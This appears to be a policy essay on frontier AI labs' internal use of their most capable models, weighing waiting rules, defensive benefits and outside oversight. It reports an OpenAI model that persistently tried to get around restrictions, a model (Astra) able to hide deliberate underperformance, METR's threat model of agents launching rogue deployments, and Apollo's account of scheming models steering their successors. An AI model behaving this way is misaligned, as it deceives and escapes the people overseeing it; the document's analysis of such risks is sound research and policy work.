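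A simple calculation gives an idea of the effect. Suppose that researchers continue with the previous model during the wait, and that the new model would let them work s times as fast. A wait of w days then delays progress by:

delay = w · (1 − 1/s)

A 14-day wait delays research by a little under five days if the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, and by seven days if it doubles the speed. The delay is always shorter than the wait, but it recurs with each new model and grows as models become more useful for research.

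*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a more detailed estimate by forecasters at the AI Futures Project. They estimate that if Anthropic's wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. They expect that the legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days proposed by Amodei would delay it by about two months. In their model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones it by only two or three days because other research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

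The 14-day rule depends on separating capabilities research from safety research, but the two overlap. OpenAI made its long-running model more obedient partly by training it to remember instructions better during long tasks, which would also make it more useful for almost any long project. Outsiders also can't easily verify Anthropic's account of its delay. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether the company might have finished a round of pretraining and moved its computing power to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

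### The case for keeping the full model in use

One argument for using the full model internally is defence. OpenAI believes defenders have a short time when advanced AI can help them find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. A developer that didn't use its best model would lose part of that advantage. OpenAI also tests its isolated research environment by having teams of its strongest models attack it. A weaker model might miss a gap that the model in training could find.

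Researchers also need the full model for safety work, not just for measuring its abilities, because a method for controlling a weaker model may not work on a stronger one. Anthropic makes a similar argument against pausing alone. According to GovAI, the company argues in its policy that it could no longer do safety research if it fell behind. Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the most advanced systems first. He also expects AI to be among the best defences against other AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously.

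OpenAI's experience with its long-running model supports using a model internally, with limited access, to improve safeguards. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed how persistently the model would try to get around restrictions. Because only some employees had access and the company was monitoring them, it could suspend access, turn the failures into new tests, retrain the model and add monitoring of whole tasks. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged all the missed ones to be minor. It then restored limited access, and when it described the case in July, it had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since.

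These are good reasons to let some employees use the full model for particular purposes, but weaker reasons to let it write most of the company's code or run its research, where the benefit is mainly commercial. The long-running model passed OpenAI's tests before staff discovered its faults, so an alignment check before internal use can reduce the risk but can't rule out faults that the check misses. A more capable model's first failure might do more damage than an unwanted post in a contest.

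### The case against

Before these incidents, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that the usual emphasis on testing a model just before public release was misplaced. It recommended testing for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and forecasting what a model will be able to do so that a company can avoid developing one its safeguards can't handle. This goes beyond OpenAI's rule, which requires the company to protect a model once it discovers that the model is Critical.

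For METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR examined the danger of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It assessed whether the agents could take harmful actions, might attempt them, and could get past the companies' defences.

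METR concluded that agents in use at the time could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not make one that would be very hard to stop. It expected this protection to weaken substantially within months. The assessment predates Astra, so it probably underestimates the hacking ability of models at the end of the year, though the companies have strengthened their controls since.

The arrangement had limits. Each company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its private information, and could remove details that METR considered unimportant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that mattered little to its main findings, partly to preserve its working relationships. Still, METR assessed the companies' internal use at a set time instead of waiting for a product launch, and the final report did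 not need the companies' approval. METR wants such assessments to become regular practice across the industry.

Apollo Research's objection is to prolonged internal use without outside checks. Stix and colleagues describe a "scheming" model, which secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. If the company uses it to automate research, the model could gain access to more computing power and influence the training of its successors. It might even do the safety research that should have exposed it. The nearest evidence from Astra is that it could hide deliberate underperformance when told to, which doesn't show that it had a motive to do so.

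Stix and colleagues also worry that even if the model is perfectly obedient, a company that uses it to greatly speed up its own research could gain economic and political power faster than governments notice. Stronger protection against theft or rogue agents would not prevent this, and might even prolong the company's lead by keeping competitors from the model. They therefore recommend that companies limit which employees can use the most advanced systems, create a board to oversee internal deployment, and share information about those systems with government agencies.

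Some employees think that even monitored internal use is becoming too dangerous. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said the companies had found their most advanced models difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some believed that researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety. The sources were anonymous, but they had better access to unreleased models than most outside critics.

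One proposal would take reduced release to its limit by keeping the most capable models permanently inside the companies and offering the public only products built with them. This could prevent outsiders from misusing the full model, but Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". *Beware delaying public deployment* adds that a large gap between public and internal models could be harmful. If a dangerous AI had already taken over a company's research, a rule that applied only at public release would probably come too late.

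Amodei accepts part of this argument. He proposes that companies assess the risks each time they start training or internally deploying a new frontier model, and that independent evaluators work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators. He also wants governments to be able, under a defined procedure, to block internal use that poses an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland supports that power but doubts that any procedure can avoid disputed judgements while the science of measuring AI risk is so immature. His group would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China.
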